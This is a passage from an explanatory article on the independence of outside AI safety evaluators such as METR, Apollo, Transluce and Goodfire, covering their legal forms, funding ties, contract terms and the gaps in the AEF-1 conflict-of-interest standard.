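OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, which is only partly right. The forum had published its conditions for embedded evaluators two months earlier, and AEF-1 already covered outside evaluations in general. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

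The timing of publication matters as well as the content. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense if a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but less so if it finds that the company's tests for deception are poor. Readers can check whether the contract sets a fixed number of days, since a developer could use an open-ended right to fix problems to keep delaying publication.

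### What the legal form predicts

An assessor's legal form predicts which filings a reader can find and whether the assessor has shareholders who could profit from a sale to a developer, as Apollo and Goodfire do. In this program, legal form also predicts whether the assessor is paid, but mostly by choice. METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI for their assessments, though they could legally charge one.

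Legal form is a poor guide to what an assessor may publish. Apollo has a clearer published limit on redactions than Transluce, although Apollo is a company and Transluce is a charity. Apollo and Goodfire are both public benefit corporations, but Apollo will write two public reports while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected because of its agreement with OpenAI, not because of its tax status.

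A regulator that accepted only charities would exclude Apollo without removing any of the limits on Transluce. It would do better to require every evaluator to publish its main owners and donors, its income from each developer and the contract terms that affect its report.

An evaluator's good intentions do not guarantee it good access terms either. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the forum's letter requesting access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Two months later, Transluce accepted much less access. It was open about this and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the compromise may prove worthwhile. An evaluator can get only the access a developer is willing to offer, whether the evaluator is a charity or a company.

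### Does a charity cut the ties?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that charitable status does little to separate evaluators from the AI industry. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if a charity funded by investors in oil companies such as BP and Shell paid for the environmental inspectors.

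The comparison is fair when the question is public trust, but tax law has no test for whether a charity's donor also owns part of a developer. The ties can also connect evaluators to each other. For instance, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, so OpenAI's four assessors are slightly less separate than four unconnected organizations would be.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. These steps remove a personal motive but may leave an institutional one, because a foundation that still holds shares in a developer can give away more money if the developer prospers. A careful reader would therefore check what a major donor's foundation owns.

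People involved in the forum answered the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. The second post therefore discusses AEF-1 and identifies several gaps in it, two of which matter most here.

First, the checklist does not cover **recent employment**. Its question applies only to staff who work for a developer while evaluating it, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

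Bak-Coleman reports that one contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention it. Bak-Coleman also reports that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's assessment of the company in November 2026, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "no".

The Anthropic case also counts in METR's favor. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR disclosed more than that question required. The assessment dealt with how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development, and NPR reports that it prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation. This is evidence against the idea that such ties always produce flattering results, though one critical report cannot prove that the evaluator's job prospects had no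 effect.

The other gap is **control by a competitor**. AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests it, but does not expressly forbid a rival from doing so. For example, OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. A rival's influence could make an evaluator too harsh instead of too lenient. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire raises the question of competitor control, though Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any.

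When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they count ties to companies that make competing products as conflicts of interest. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work but leave the conclusions to colleagues. This would suit a field with few experts better than a complete ban on hiring from developers.

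Some evaluators already go beyond AEF-1. Under METR's conflict policy, staff imagine publishing full details of a conflict and judge whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from each developer's employees. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the protocols for its program. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it assesses. Readers should check how long it lasts and whether it covers discussions about a job.

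The hardest gap to close is that an evaluator may soften a report because it hopes the developer will invite it back. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. Tax returns, charters and investor lists don't reveal the motive either. A reader can only look at the evaluator's record over several years, including whether it has criticized a developer while it still needed access from that developer, and how the developer responded.
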